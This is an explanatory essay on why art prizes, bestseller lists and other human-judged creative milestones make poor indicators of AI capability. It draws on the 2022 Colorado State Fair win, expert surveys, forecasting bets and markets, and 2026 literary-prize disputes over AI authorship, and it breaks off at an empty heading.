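# Why human-judged creative milestones make poor indicators of AI capability

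## What a creative milestone is, and what a capability indicator has to do

A creative milestone is an event in the arts, such as an artificial intelligence (AI) winning an art prize, writing a bestseller or producing a book of Pulitzer quality, that people take as a sign that AI has reached some level of capability. People have long used such events in predictions about AI, partly because a prize is easy to understand, whereas a score on a technical test means little to most people. Several of these events have now happened or nearly happened, and each time people have argued about whether they counted.

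A capability is something an AI system can do if a competent person sets it the task, whether or not anyone has. Nobody can observe a capability directly, so people infer what AI systems can do from results. A result used this way is a capability indicator. Informed people must be able to agree on whether the result occurred. Resolution criteria serve this purpose by setting out in writing what counts as the forecast event happening and who decides. The result must also be much more likely if the systems have the ability than if they lack it. Creative milestones have problems with both requirements, and most of these problems were already present when a small prize was awarded at a state fair in 2022.

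### The Colorado State Fair

In August 2022 Jason Allen, who ran a tabletop game studio, won a first prize at the Colorado State Fair with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture he had made with Midjourney, a program that generates images from written descriptions. Roose (2022) reports in *An A.I.-Generated Picture Won an Art Prize. Artists Aren't Happy* that Allen had started playing with such programs only that year, and entered the fair to "demonstrate to people how great this art is".

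That year's rulebook, the Colorado State Fair's *Fine Arts Exhibition* (2022), separated professionals from "emerging artists", meaning mostly students and amateurs. Allen entered the emerging division's category for digital arts and digitally manipulated photography. An entry cost $11, first place paid $300, and only Colorado residents could enter. The rulebook defined digital art as any artistic practice using "digital technology as part of the creative or presentation process". It called for original artwork but didn't define "original" or mention AI.

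The field was small. Metz, in *AI won an art contest, and artists are furious*, counted 18 pieces in Allen's category and division, three by Allen and the rest by ten other people. Hyperallergic's *AI Beats Out Human Artists at Art Competition* put the category at 21 entries, out of 596 in the whole fine arts contest. Both counts could be right if the jurors rejected three pieces before the show, but neither outlet explained the difference.

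Allen said he worked on the pictures for more than 80 hours. Metz reported that he began with phrases that produced women in frilly dresses and space helmets, adjusted the wording for things like lighting and color harmony, and went through 900 versions to get three he wanted to enter. He repaired those in Photoshop. Midjourney had generated one woman in the winning picture without a head, so he added one with wavy, dark hair. He used a second AI program, Gigapixel, to raise the resolution, and a local shop printed the pictures on canvas.

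The figures vary by source. Allen's first announcement, which appears in Boing Boing's *Jason Allen takes 1st place in digital category at Colorado State Fair* (2022), mentioned "100s of images" and many weeks of tuning. He later sought copyright in the picture, a dispute that had already lasted three years when 404 Media published *Creator of Infamous AI Painting Tells Court He's a Real Artist*. In that dispute he cited 624 iterations and roughly 110 hours, according to BluPrint. The first count may be of images and the second of rounds of prompting. All the figures come from Allen, who had a legal reason to stress his labor by the time he gave the larger estimate of hours.

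The most disputed question is what the fair knew about the picture's origin. Roose reported that the entry bore the name "Jason M. Allen via Midjourney", and that Olga Robak, a spokeswoman for the state agriculture department, which oversees the fair, considered this adequate disclosure. Yet the category's two judges did not know that Midjourney was an AI program. One of them, the artist and art teacher Cal Duran, told Metz that the piece mentioned Midjourney but that he had not realized what this implied.

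Allen's accounts of the handover do not quite match either. In KOAA's local television report *AI-created artwork wins first place at Colorado State Fair, artist receives criticism*, he recalled that the judges asked how he had made the work, and that he said he had used his computer and Midjourney, without explaining the whole process. In Smithsonian magazine's *Art Made With Artificial Intelligence Wins at State Fair*, he told fair officials instead, when he dropped off the picture. The second version fits the rulebook better, since the jury met behind closed doors. The "judges" in the first version may have been staff at the receiving desk. The Verge's *An AI-generated artwork’s state fair victory fuels arguments over ‘what art is’* reports that when another Midjourney user asked Allen whether he had explained what the software did, he replied, "Should I have explained what Midjourney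 was?"

So it is possible that nobody lied. Allen named a product that few people besides enthusiasts knew in the summer of 2022, and the two judges did not recognize the name.

Both judges said afterward that they would have given him first place even if they had known the work's origin. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they said it after the prize had been awarded and the story had spread, when any other answer would have meant disowning their decision. One Midjourney user in The Verge's report was ready to bet "a substantial sum" that judges who knew would have chosen differently. Nobody ran the same contest with the origin disclosed, so the question can't be settled.

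Allen announced the win to other Midjourney users, the news reached Twitter, and one hostile tweet received almost 90,000 likes, according to Hyperallergic. But by September 2 nobody had filed a formal grievance with the fair. Scott Stoller, the fair's general manager, told KOAA that he had found nothing in the requirements that prohibited the entry. He also wondered whether the fair should exclude such work the following year.

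Instead, the Colorado State Fair's next rulebook, *Fine Arts Exhibition* (2023), required artists to disclose any use of an "Artificial Intelligence Generator" and added AI-generated art by name to the digital category. It also defined original art as work that comes directly from the artist's hand or from "a tool controlled by their hand(s)". It is unclear how a typed prompt meets that definition. The disclosure requirement and the definition both remain in the fair's *2026 Fine Arts Exhibition Competition and Entry Requirements* (2026), and artists now make the disclosure by choosing Y or N on the *2026 Fine Arts Competition Entry Form* (2026). Under the 2023 change, judges would see the declaration and use their own discretion, as Stoller explained in KOAA's *Controversial AI-created artwork that won first place, sparks changes*, and visitors would see it too.

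### From ability to headline

Several steps separated what Midjourney could do from what people read about it, and each depended on people. Someone had to use the model well and enter the work, and the contest had to accept it as eligible. People had to learn where it came from, a jury had to prefer it, and the public then had to decide what the result meant. Inferring the model's ability from the headline requires reasoning back through all of these steps, and the inference can fail at any of them.

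The ribbon went to a joint product and doesn't show how much Midjourney and Allen each contributed. Midjourney generated the images. Allen wrote the prompts, made repairs and chose three pictures out of 900, and choosing from many outputs raises the quality of what a judge sees. He told other users that his Photoshop editing made up "at least 10%" of the work. Someone who had predicted in 2021 that "an AI-generated image will win an art competition" would have had to decide whether a picture with a hand-repaired head qualified, and whether the amateur division of one category at a state fair was the kind of art competition they meant. Without resolution criteria, two honest people could have disagreed about whether the prediction had come true.

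Whether anyone enters an AI work in a contest depends on personal motives. Allen was curious and wanted to make a statement. Had he not entered, Midjourney would have had exactly the same abilities, but there would have been no milestone. Eligibility also depends on people's decisions. The 2022 rules let the picture in because whoever wrote them had not thought about AI, and if Stoller had chosen to exclude AI work, no later model could have won in Pueblo, however good it was. The lack of a prize is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the ability. If the ability exists and each of the five links up to the jury's verdict holds four times in five, all five hold only about one time in three.

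Knowing that a work was made with AI can affect both whether its success is counted and how it is judged. An entrant who never disclosed the use of AI might have won the same ribbon as Allen, but nobody could have counted the win as an AI success. An entrant who explained everything to the jury might have been judged differently than Allen was.

Two jurors preferred one picture to perhaps fifteen others by amateurs from a single state. They did not rule on whether AI was better than human artists in general, but Hyperallergic's headline described AI as beating human artists, and Allen told Roose, "Art is dead, dude. It's over. A.I. won. Humans lost."

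The following year's results offer a rough check on whether ribbons measure AI capability. Image generators had improved, and many more people were using them. Smithsonian magazine's *Art Made With A.I. Won a State Fair Last Year* (2023) reports that 19 of the 55 entries in the 2023 digital category involved AI. Only one of the 19 placed, taking third in the professional division, whereas a random draw would have given them about two of the six top-three places across the two divisions. Allen entered again and finished outside the top three, though one of his pieces won a sponsored award. Somebody tracking AI by its ribbons in Pueblo would have concluded that it had got worse at making pictures. In fact, the size of the field and what the judges knew had changed in ways that were less favorable to AI entries.

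### How much one result should move anyone

Statisticians have a measure for the strength of evidence, the likelihood ratio. It is how much more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if the claim is false. At a ratio of 1 the observation says nothing about the claim, since it was equally likely either way. With invented figures:

A win has a 60 percent chance if the claim is true and a 20 percent chance if it is false. The ratio is 60 ÷ 20 = 3, so someone who gave the claim even odds before a win should give it 3 to 1 odds afterward.

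By the same figures, a year without a win is weak evidence against the claim. It is half as likely if the claim is true (40 percent) as if it is false (80 percent), so it should move even odds on the claim only to 1 to 2.

The ratio depends on both the observation and the claim being tested, and most of the quarrel over Allen's picture came from people applying his win to different claims. One modest claim is that in 2022 a determined amateur with Midjourney and Photoshop could make a picture that some judges would prefer to the digital work of local amateurs. The win could hardly have occurred if that were false, so the ratio is very high. The online argument was mostly about a stronger claim, that image models had drawn level with professional artists. The win is weak evidence for that claim, because a persistent entrant with 900 images to choose from and ten amateur rivals had a fair chance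 in that contest even if the models were nowhere near professional standard. The ratio therefore cannot be far above 1.

### The case for the ribbon

The prize still meant something. Software can estimate whether an image matches its description, or how closely a batch of images resembles a batch of photographs, but it is much worse at telling whether anyone wants to keep looking. Dagny McKinley, a writer and artist who was the other judge, told Hyperallergic that the story in the picture drew her first, with its stage and its actors facing away toward another world, and that the work "makes you want to sit with it for a while". Making a viewer want to do that is close to the whole point of a picture. Allen also sold two of his three canvases, including the winner for $750, so at least one person outside the jury liked it enough to buy it.

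The competition had advantages that are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. Midjourney's makers had no hand in setting the task, writing the rules or choosing the judges. The other entrants had paid $11 to enter and were trying to win, whereas the people who provide the human baseline in many tests work for a flat fee and have no reason to do their best. A jury can also mark a work down for a fault that a benchmark's designers didn't anticipate, or because it finds the work dull.

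Duran and McKinley judged human and AI work side by side without knowing that any of it came from a model. Critics held this against Allen, which is reasonable as a complaint about fairness, but it was the contest's best feature as a measurement. The judging had most of what researchers try to arrange in a blind comparison, a test in which judges rate both kinds of work without knowing which is which. Nobody had planned it, and the 2023 disclosure rule ended it. The rule made the fair more honest with its jurors, but it also made the ribbons harder to interpret as evidence about the pictures alone.

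## How creative milestones are written into surveys, bets and prediction markets

For almost seventy years, forecasters have tried to avoid disputes like the one over Jason Allen's ribbon by fixing the wording of creative milestones in advance. Their wordings differ greatly in what counts as success and who decides, and there are some that no event could ever settle.

### Music that critics would accept

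In 1957, Herbert Simon gave a lecture he had written with Allen Newell, a fellow pioneer of AI research. The lecture, printed in the journal *Operations Research* early in 1958, contained four predictions for the next ten years, which the economics blog Conversable Economist reproduces. One was that a computer would write music "accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value". Another was that a computer would be the world chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition".

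The chess forecast came close to being resolvable, meaning that informed people could have agreed on the outcome. Chess has a world title, and everyone knows who holds it. Simon and Newell foresaw that the rules might bar a machine from competing, but in that case their proviso cancels the forecast, and someone has to arrange a match outside the championship to find out how well the machine plays. IBM arranged one for its computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov over six games in 1997, some thirty years after the deadline. The score was good evidence of Deep Blue's strength, even though the match didn't make it world champion.

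The music forecast had no title that could settle it. Simon and Newell did not say which critics had to approve, how many, or how much value counted as considerable. In the same lecture, Simon mentioned that ILLIAC, a computer at the University of Illinois, was already composing music, and that "a competent judge" had told him the result was "aesthetically interesting". On a generous reading, the prediction needed only a few more favorable critics to come true that day. A skeptic ten years later could have dismissed any amount of praise as faint or as coming from the wrong critics. Both readers could have cited the same reviews, and nobody had been named to decide between them.

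### The AI Impacts surveys

In 2016 Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, and several colleagues asked machine learning researchers when AI would manage each of 32 tasks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports answers from 352 people who had published at two leading conferences. Three of the tasks were creative. One was to write a piece of fiction, long or short, "good enough to make it" onto the New York Times best-seller list. Another was to compose a song "good enough to reach the US Top 40" and output it as a complete audio file. The third was to produce a song that experienced listeners could not tell from a new one by a particular artist, such as Taylor Swift.

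The wording of the Taylor Swift task includes a test that anyone with a model and a group of fans could run in an afternoon, once they had decided how many fans and songs to use. The bestseller and Top 40 tasks draw on the prestige of a chart but don't require a place on it. A song, for example, only has to be good enough to reach the Top 40, and the survey didn't specify who would judge that.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023 with almost the same questions. Researchers can reduce the answers to a single year in more than one way, which explains some of the conflicting dates in circulation. The simple way is to take the median answer to the question of when AI will have an even chance of managing the task. *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, lists these medians for 2016 and 2022. Grace's team instead fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's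 answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50 percent. The Decoder's *A survey of 2778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community is* and Gizmodo reported dates from the later rounds that appear to come from these averaged curves.

| Survey | Respondents | Top 40 song | Bestseller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2026 (median answer), 2027 (pooled curve) | 2046 (median answer), 2049 (pooled curve) |
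| 2022 | 738 | 2029 (median answer) | 2032 (median answer), about 2038 (pooled curve) |
| 2023 | 2,778 | before 2030 (pooled curve) | about 2030 (pooled curve) |

The surveys' total respondent counts overstate how many people forecast each creative milestone, because each person saw only a few of the tasks. In the 2016 survey, 27 people estimated a date for the bestseller and 38 for the Top 40 song. By 2023, each task had around 250 estimates.

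Between 2016 and 2022, the median forecast for the bestseller moved fourteen years earlier, while the one for the hit song moved three years later. The next round was in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* compared the 2022 and 2023 rounds among people who had answered the same version of the questions. The bestseller had moved about six years closer, with a margin of error from roughly two and a half to ten years. The Top 40 song had moved by less than three years, which could easily be chance.

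*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, reports a 2019 survey whose respondents put the bestseller milestone at 2034. It also gives the 2016 survey's figure as 2059, ten years later than the date in that survey's own abstract. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that Zhang's team reworded many questions, so much of the 2019 data can't be compared directly with the other rounds. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, from October 2025, Grace mentions her fourth survey, run in 2024, with results "coming soon".

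None of these dates should be treated as accurate to within a few years, because the answers can depend on how the question is worded. For every timing question, Grace's team asked half the respondents for the year by which a task would have a given chance of being possible, and the other half for the chance that it would be possible by a given year. The two forms should give consistent answers, but for the Top 40 song in 2016 they did not. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, notes that respondents asked when the chance would reach 50 percent said in ten years, while those asked for the chance at ten years said 27.5 percent.

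Alexander found that respondents in the 2022 round predicted AI would accomplish the survey's poker task in 2027, even though a poker program had beaten top professionals in 2019 and three judges agreed that this met the task. He suspects that people answer such questions by choosing a number of years that sounds reasonable, a few for something easy and decades for something hard, regardless of when they are asked. If he is right, the dates for creative tasks are mostly a ranking of how hard the tasks sounded to computer scientists. Writing a bestseller sounded much harder than writing a hit song to respondents in 2016, but only slightly harder to those in 2022.

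### What "feasible" leaves open

All the AI Impacts task questions are about feasibility. Respondents were to count a task as feasible if one of the "best resourced labs" could do it within a year, regardless of whether any lab would choose to.

The definition made sense because machine learning researchers know something about what a lab could build, but have no special knowledge of what its managers will want to build, and still less of what publishers will buy. Without it, their forecasts would have mixed technical judgment with guesses about the book trade.

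However, a question about what AI labs could produce may never resolve. Suppose a leading lab could have produced a bestseller-grade novel in 2025 but put all its people on coding tools. Forecasters who had named 2025 would have been right, but nobody would ever know. No number of years without an AI bestseller can refute the claim that a lab could have made one. A success would prove that the capability exists, but would show only the latest date by which it could have arrived. If the first AI novel of the right quality appears in 2031, forecasters who named 2026 and 2030 can both claim to have been right.

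The bestseller task combines two hypotheticals, that a lab could build a system and that the system's book could make the list. The list records which books sold, and sales depend on the publisher, the publicity and the name on the cover as well as on the prose. Many human novels are good enough for the list but sell only a few hundred copies. A dull book might also reach the list because people were curious about a novel by a machine, and they would then have to argue about whether it had been "good enough" or merely the first.

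Levermore could not observe feasibility when he scored the 2016 forecasts in early 2023, so he checked whether an AI system had publicly done each task by a year after the date in the forecast. He judged that 10 of the 32 tasks had happened, with a 90 percent confidence range of 7 to 15. That is a very wide range for a count of things that had or had not already occurred. He thought the count was probably low, since labs may do things in private, and that questions about what has happened would be easier to score than questions about what is feasible. Alexander, who graded the same list, called the job "hard and subjective" and marked all three creative tasks as not yet done.

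People who retell the results tend to drop the definition. Even the abstract of the 2017 paper has AI "writing a bestselling book (by 2049)". Alexander's table changes "good enough to make" the list to "becomes" a bestseller, and The Decoder reported that researchers expected AI to write a bestseller around 2030. This changes the forecast, because a book becomes a bestseller only if somebody wants it written, publishes it and sells it. That is less likely to have happened by any given date than the capability the researchers were forecasting. A reader who checks the lists in 2030 and finds no AI novel will conclude that the experts were too optimistic, though they may have been right about what the models could do.

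### The Marcus–Brundage bet

People who make a bet have a reason to word it carefully, because one of them will have to pay. Alexander made one about image generators in 2022. On December 30, 2024, Gary Marcus, a scientist and author known for his skepticism about generative AI, made a broader bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October. They agreed on ten tasks. If AI systems can perform eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

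At those odds, Brundage needs a 10 in 11 chance of winning, or about 91 percent, to break even on average. The two wrote that the odds reflect Brundage's confidence and warned readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from them. Each has also pledged to donate his sum even if he wins, so winning saves neither man any money. The winner chooses where all $22,000 goes.

Four of the tasks are things an ordinary adult might be expected to do: following a new film, following a new novel, writing short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts, and learning almost any new video game within minutes or hours. Two require professional skill: writing persuasive legal briefs with no made-up cases and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The remaining four are at the limit of human ability. AI would have to translate mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer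 can check. It would also have to write "Pulitzer-caliber books, fiction and non-fiction", write "Oscar-caliber screenplays" and make Nobel-caliber discoveries, all three "with little or no human involvement".

The word "caliber" avoids the eligibility problem that Simon and Newell handled with their chess proviso. It doesn't matter whether the Pulitzer board would accept a machine's novel, because the novel only has to be as good as the ones that win. But there is no annual announcement of which novels reach that caliber, as there is for the prize itself. A juror might take the word to mean the level of a typical winner, of the weakest winner in living memory, or of the many good books that were never in the running. The terms also don't quantify "little" involvement, so it is unclear whether a person may read two hundred drafts and submit the best one, much as Allen did with his pictures.

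After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the proof task, he and Ernest Davis, who had originally framed it, made it more exact. The revised task uses 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, all drawing on results already in formal libraries, and passing requires 20 out of 20. The Pulitzer and Oscar items received no comparable revision, and it is hard to think of an equivalent standard for a screenplay.

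Instead they go to a panel of judges, whom the two men will choose by mutual agreement. The judges have "broad discretion", may consult anyone they like, and can take months to decide. The bet will therefore probably end with a verdict, but other informed readers may disagree with it, most likely on the two literary items.

Marcus and Brundage also included a feasibility clause so that a task would not count as failed merely because no system had tried it, for instance because there was no money in it. A task counts if AI could do it by the deadline at modest cost, which they put at around $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. This is a much tighter limit than a top lab could manage in a year. Anyone with the budget could try the task, but the terms don't oblige anyone to do so. If nobody spends the money on a novel, the judges will have no book to assess and will have to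 decide whether AI could have written one.

The judges may never need to rule on the Pulitzer and Oscar items. Brundage needs eight successes out of ten, so those two items decide the bet only if AI passes exactly six or seven of the other eight. If it passes all eight, he has already won, and if it passes five or fewer, he has lost. A win for either man therefore wouldn't, on its own, show whether AI can write a great book. As of December 2026, the deadline is more than a year away, and the judges may need part of 2028 to decide.

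### A bestseller on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where people forecast events and are scored on their accuracy. One of its questions, *Will a book written by a language model make the NY Times*, is about whether such a book will reach the newspaper's best-seller list before 2030. In December 2024, the site's forecast was 65 percent, based on 266 forecasters, with a range of 45 to 75 percent.

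This question adapts the AI Impacts task, replacing whether AI could write such a book with whether one appears on a published list by a deadline. Nobody has to judge whether the book was good enough. The deadline also means that the question can resolve as No, which a pure feasibility question can't. A similar Metaculus question is about an AI song reaching the Billboard top 20.

The difficulty now lies in the words "written by". If a novelist has a model draft every chapter and then rewrites half of the sentences, some readers would count the book as written by AI and others would not. If the novelist keeps the model's role secret, nobody else will know to consider it. The question could therefore resolve as No in 2030 even if several AI-written books had sold in great numbers under human names. The question's title also has no proviso like the one about chess, so read literally, it would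 resolve as No if the newspaper stopped listing AI-written books, however well they sold.

The 65 percent forecast seems inconsistent with the surveys. A language model's book can make the list before 2030 only if writing such a book is feasible by then, so the event can't be more likely than the feasibility. Yet the researchers in the 2023 survey gave about an even chance of feasibility by around 2030, and a year later the Metaculus forecasters gave the event a higher chance. Part of the gap may be due to a year of progress or to more optimistic forecasters. But some of the forecasters probably had a looser idea of "written by" than the researchers had of a machine writing a novel, and the 65 percent figure doesn't show how many.

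### The LEAP scenarios

The most elaborate attempt so far is a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. Its members are AI scientists, industry figures, policy researchers, economists and people with a strong forecasting record. Some of the forecasters are "superforecasters", most of whom earned the label by finishing in the top 2 percent for accuracy in a government-run geopolitical tournament. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, covers the panel's first three survey rounds.

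The first round included three scenarios for the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, distinguished partly by the creative work AI can do. In the slow scenario, AI writes respectable short stories, but its full-length novels still need heavy human rewriting. It can also make a three-minute song that people would "blindly judge" to be as good as one from a major record label. In the rapid scenario, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize.

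These descriptions concern what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it, but they set two conditions. The computing must cost no more than a suitable 2025 professional would be paid for working the same length of time, and the AI must do the task about as reliably as professionals do. The reliability condition is odd for novels, since very few professional novelists ever write a book worthy of a Pulitzer. Read literally, it might allow a model that managed it once in a thousand tries.

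The song is the best-specified creative milestone in any of these proposals. It includes a rival product and a method, a blind comparison, which a lab could run now. Somebody would still have to choose the listeners and decide whether the rival is a hit single or a lesser-known album track. But a verdict on the song will not decide the forecast, because the panel does not resolve the scenarios item by item.

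Instead, the question resolves by a vote. At the end of 2030 the panelists are to choose the scenario that best matches the general level of AI progress. In 2025 they had to predict what percentage of panelists would choose each one. Forecasting researchers call this intersubjective resolution. When no outside fact will settle a question, they score people on how well they predict what their peers will say later. This avoids the problem with the 1958 music forecast, because a vote always produces a result, but the result measures the panel's opinion.

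The institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, first presented the answers as probabilities, with the average expert giving the rapid scenario a 23 percent chance and the slow one a 28 percent chance. A critic objected that nobody could derive probabilities from what the panelists had been asked, because a predicted share of the vote is not the same as a chance of winning. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to get 55 percent of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win.

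When a panelist answers 23 percent for the rapid scenario, the figure is the chance that a panelist picked at random in 2030 will favor it, not the chance that it will win the vote. One panelist might be sure that opinion in 2030 will be divided and that 23 percent will choose the scenario. Another might think there is a 23 percent chance of changes so dramatic that everybody chooses it, and that otherwise nobody will. Both can honestly answer 23, the second by averaging over the two outcomes, but the first gives the scenario virtually no chance of winning the vote, while the second gives it nearly one in four.

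One of the report's authors, speaking personally, defended the presentation, arguing that intersubjective resolution has a research literature behind it and is one of the few methods that can reward accurate answers to a question this broad. The author also pointed out that most LEAP questions can be settled by facts, but agreed that the write-up should have made clear that panelists were choosing the best match among three scenarios. By early December 2025, the institute had changed the wording in both the report and the announcement. In the corrected sentence, the average expert predicts that 23 percent of panelists will say the rapid scenario is closest.

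The correction did not address the critic's second complaint, that the slow scenario already seemed to describe something close to human-level AI and there was no option for anything slower. The author replied that a panelist who expected less could still pick "slow" as the nearest match, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. People reading the same paragraphs in the same year disagreed about whether the events described were in the past or far in the future, and the voters in 2030 will have to work from the same text.

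The institute still uses the idea. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* describes the panel's eighth round, in April and May 2026, when the institute asked for timelines for a "rapid AI progress" scenario. A date is easier to understand than a share of votes, but somebody will still have to decide when the scenario has arrived, which includes judging whether the novels are good enough for a prize.

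## How much of a prize-winning work the AI made, and how anyone finds out

The bet between Marcus and Brundage calls for books made "with little or no human involvement", and the Metaculus question calls for a bestseller "written by" a language model. Nobody can resolve either one without knowing how much of the book a model wrote. Writers use models for anything from a single name to a whole manuscript, and often only the writer knows how much the model contributed.

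### From ten words to a whole novel

AI contributions to a text fall on a rough scale. At the low end, a model supplies a detail, such as a name or a phrase. Further up, it writes a passage, or a full draft that a person then rewrites. At the top, the person only writes prompts and chooses what to keep. Prizewinning writers have acknowledged using AI at each of these levels.

Philippe Jaenada says a chatbot wrote ten words of *L'Inconnue du quai de Javel*, the novel that won him the 2026 Prix Goncourt, France's top literary prize. It is a very long book about the unsolved murder of a young woman in the late 1940s. Euronews' *Winner of France's top literary prize admits using AI for novel* (2026) reported that he talked about his use of AI on the radio the day after he won. Blick's *Polémique au Goncourt* (2026) gives details from a statement he issued after the admission caused an argument.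 He had asked two chatbots whether a woman's long hair or a Paris pavement would dry faster on a mild night, and got absurdly precise answers that contradicted each other. He had also used AI to research what hot water does to a corpse's fingers. As a game, he had hidden half a sentence by AI in the text. Dozens of readers sent him guesses, all of them wrong. He later revealed the sentence on the radio, saying he wanted to end the controversy over whether he had used AI to write the book.

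Rie Kudan's *Sympathy Tower Tokyo* won the Akutagawa Prize, a leading Japanese award for new writers, in 2024. According to *Award-Winning AI Literature*, Yu's personal list of such winners, Kudan first guessed that about 5 percent of the novel involved ChatGPT, then later put it at about one page out of 143. Five percent would have been about seven pages, so her two estimates differ by a factor of seven, even though she was the one person in a position to know. She had consulted ChatGPT for the replies of an AI that appears in the story, where she presumably wanted prose that sounds like a chatbot. The prize stood, but the jury's admiration for the other 142 pages is not evidence of ChatGPT's ability.

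Rino Takinouchi's *Erinnerung*, a winner at Japan's 2026 Hoshi award, began as material from ChatGPT. Takinouchi corrected its muddled pronouns and broken logic, changed the title and the ending, and added a gene-editing element. The author's contribution is less clear for *Modest Skill "Tidying Up" Is the Strongest!*, a web novel that won both the grand prize and the readers' choice award in a 2025 fantasy contest run by the Japanese publisher AlphaPolis. Its author said that generative AI had made a large majority of the novel, so the human part could have been anything from heavy rewriting to little more than choosing among outputs. AlphaPolis canceled the print edition and a manga adaptation and changed its rules, though Yu found no confirmation that it formally revoked the awards. Of all these cases, this one is probably the best evidence of what models can do, since the AI's share was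 large and ordinary readers liked the result. It shows that a person with a model can please readers of online fantasy serials, which is still some way short of Pulitzer caliber.

Shen Yang, a journalism professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, left nearly all of the writing of his 2023 science fiction story, *The Land of Machine Memories*, to AI. He produced it in about three hours with 66 prompts, and the AI also supplied the illustrations and the pen name. He still had to steer the model. When told to write like Kafka, it described a woman standing "like a character in Kafka's works", and the remedy was to forbid the word "Kafka", according to a Chinese newspaper quoted in Language Log's *AI wins literary prize?* (2023).

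Shen's award was a second prize in a contest in Jiangsu province, though people often describe it as a national literary prize. One of the judges, Fu Changyi, had encouraged him to submit an excerpt of nearly 6,000 characters. Fu didn't tell the other judges where it came from because he wanted to see how they would respond. This made the test fair, but it was an easy one. Of nearly 200 entries, six won grand prizes, 14 won first prizes and 18 won second prizes. About one entry in five did at least as well as Shen's, so the award does little to distinguish a good story from an average one.

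All of these authors volunteered what they had done. A contest can require such disclosure, as the Colorado State Fair has since 2023, but this works only if entrants are honest and understand "use of AI" as the organizers do. The Hoshi organizers counted a story as AI-assisted when the model had apparently only named a fictional disease. If a writer denies using AI, outsiders can examine working documents, such as drafts, notes and file histories, or run the text through an AI detector, software that estimates whether it came from a model. These two kinds of evidence conflicted in two prominent disputes in 2026.

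### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

The Commonwealth Foundation in London runs an annual prize for unpublished short stories. Entry is free, and the judges don't see the writers' names. In May 2026 they gave the Caribbean regional prize, worth £2,500, to "The Serpent in the Grove" by Jamir Nazir, a writer from Trinidad. The British literary magazine Granta published the story online, as it had done with the prize's winners for more than a decade.

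On May 18, Ethan Mollick, a University of Pennsylvania professor who specializes in innovation and AI, wrote on Bluesky that it "looks like a 100% AI generated story just won" and called this a Turing test of sorts. According to Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026), the first people to raise the alarm had run the story through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. Others pointed to the style, especially the many "not this, but that" sentences and the dashes, about 28 of them in 3,385 words. Global Voices objected that people wrote this way long before language models existed.

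Some commentators treated the matter as settled. NDTV (2026) quoted the writer and researcher Nabeel Qureshi, who called the win "a major milestone for AI". Pangram's makers said they had tested every winner of the prize since 2012 and found three more AI-generated stories, two from 2026 and the overall winner from 2025.

Nazir denied the accusation. He wrote on LinkedIn that detectors are "completely unreliable" on polished human prose. He also told a journalist that chronic health conditions prevent him from typing at a desk for long, so he composes with speech-to-text software and does very little editing at the keyboard. ITWeb Africa's *AI authorship ends Granta’s partnership with Commonwealth short story* reports that he said he wrote six or seven drafts on his phone and refined each sentence.

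At first the Foundation relied on the word of the shortlisted writers, who had all stated that they used no AI. In *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize*, the Foundation's director-general, Farook (2026), explained that the prize did not use AI detectors because they make mistakes and because feeding unpublished fiction into them raises problems of consent and ownership. Until there was a reliable test suitable for unpublished work, she wrote, the prize "must operate on the principle of trust".

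Rausing (2026), the publisher of Granta, disclosed that the magazine had shown the story to the chatbot Claude and asked whether it was AI-generated. Claude answered that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human", but picked out a few oddly specific passages as signs of a possible human core. This is weak evidence, because a chatbot will give a confident opinion on almost any text, and Rausing cited no record of how often Claude is right about such things. She wrote that "perhaps we never will know" whether the judges had rewarded "an instance of AI plagiarism".

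The Foundation then spent a month on a review. Farook (2026), in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*, reported on June 22 that it had questioned all the regional winners about how they worked and examined drafts, time-stamped documents and notes, again without using detectors. She concluded, "we are satisfied that AI was not used to write the winning stories". Dancey-Downs (2026), in *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines*, notes that the Foundation went on to name Nazir the overall winner. That prize is worth £5,000.

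Granta still left, explaining that the year's selection had "caused a great deal of controversy", as quoted by Scroll.in. Its board decided to enter no more publishing partnerships in which the magazine lacks editorial control, though the magazine kept the stories on its website. The Foundation postponed the opening of the 2027 prize from autumn to January. The Lagos Review's *Commonwealth Short Story Prize delayed until 2027 over AI concerns* (2026) reports that the Foundation wanted time to revise the entry rules and prepare readers and judges to recognize AI-generated work.

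Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since withdrawing its prizes would have embarrassed the Foundation and Pangram's makers sell AI detection. Unlike its critics, the Foundation had seen the drafts, but its statement did not reproduce them, so outsiders have to trust its reading. A series of dated drafts is good evidence that somebody worked on a story over time, because faking one takes effort and foresight. Drafts are less useful for ruling out smaller AI contributions, such as a paragraph that a model generated.

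James O'Sullivan, who has written about the statistical study of literary style, saw several patterns typical of language models in the story but accepted that Nazir may have written it. He argued that anyone who calls the case a Turing test has already conceded that readers can't reliably identify human prose by reading alone. If readers can't, that is true whoever wrote the story, and it is some evidence of how good AI prose has become. But this is a much smaller claim than Qureshi's, which depends on a model having won the prize.

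### The Caine Prize

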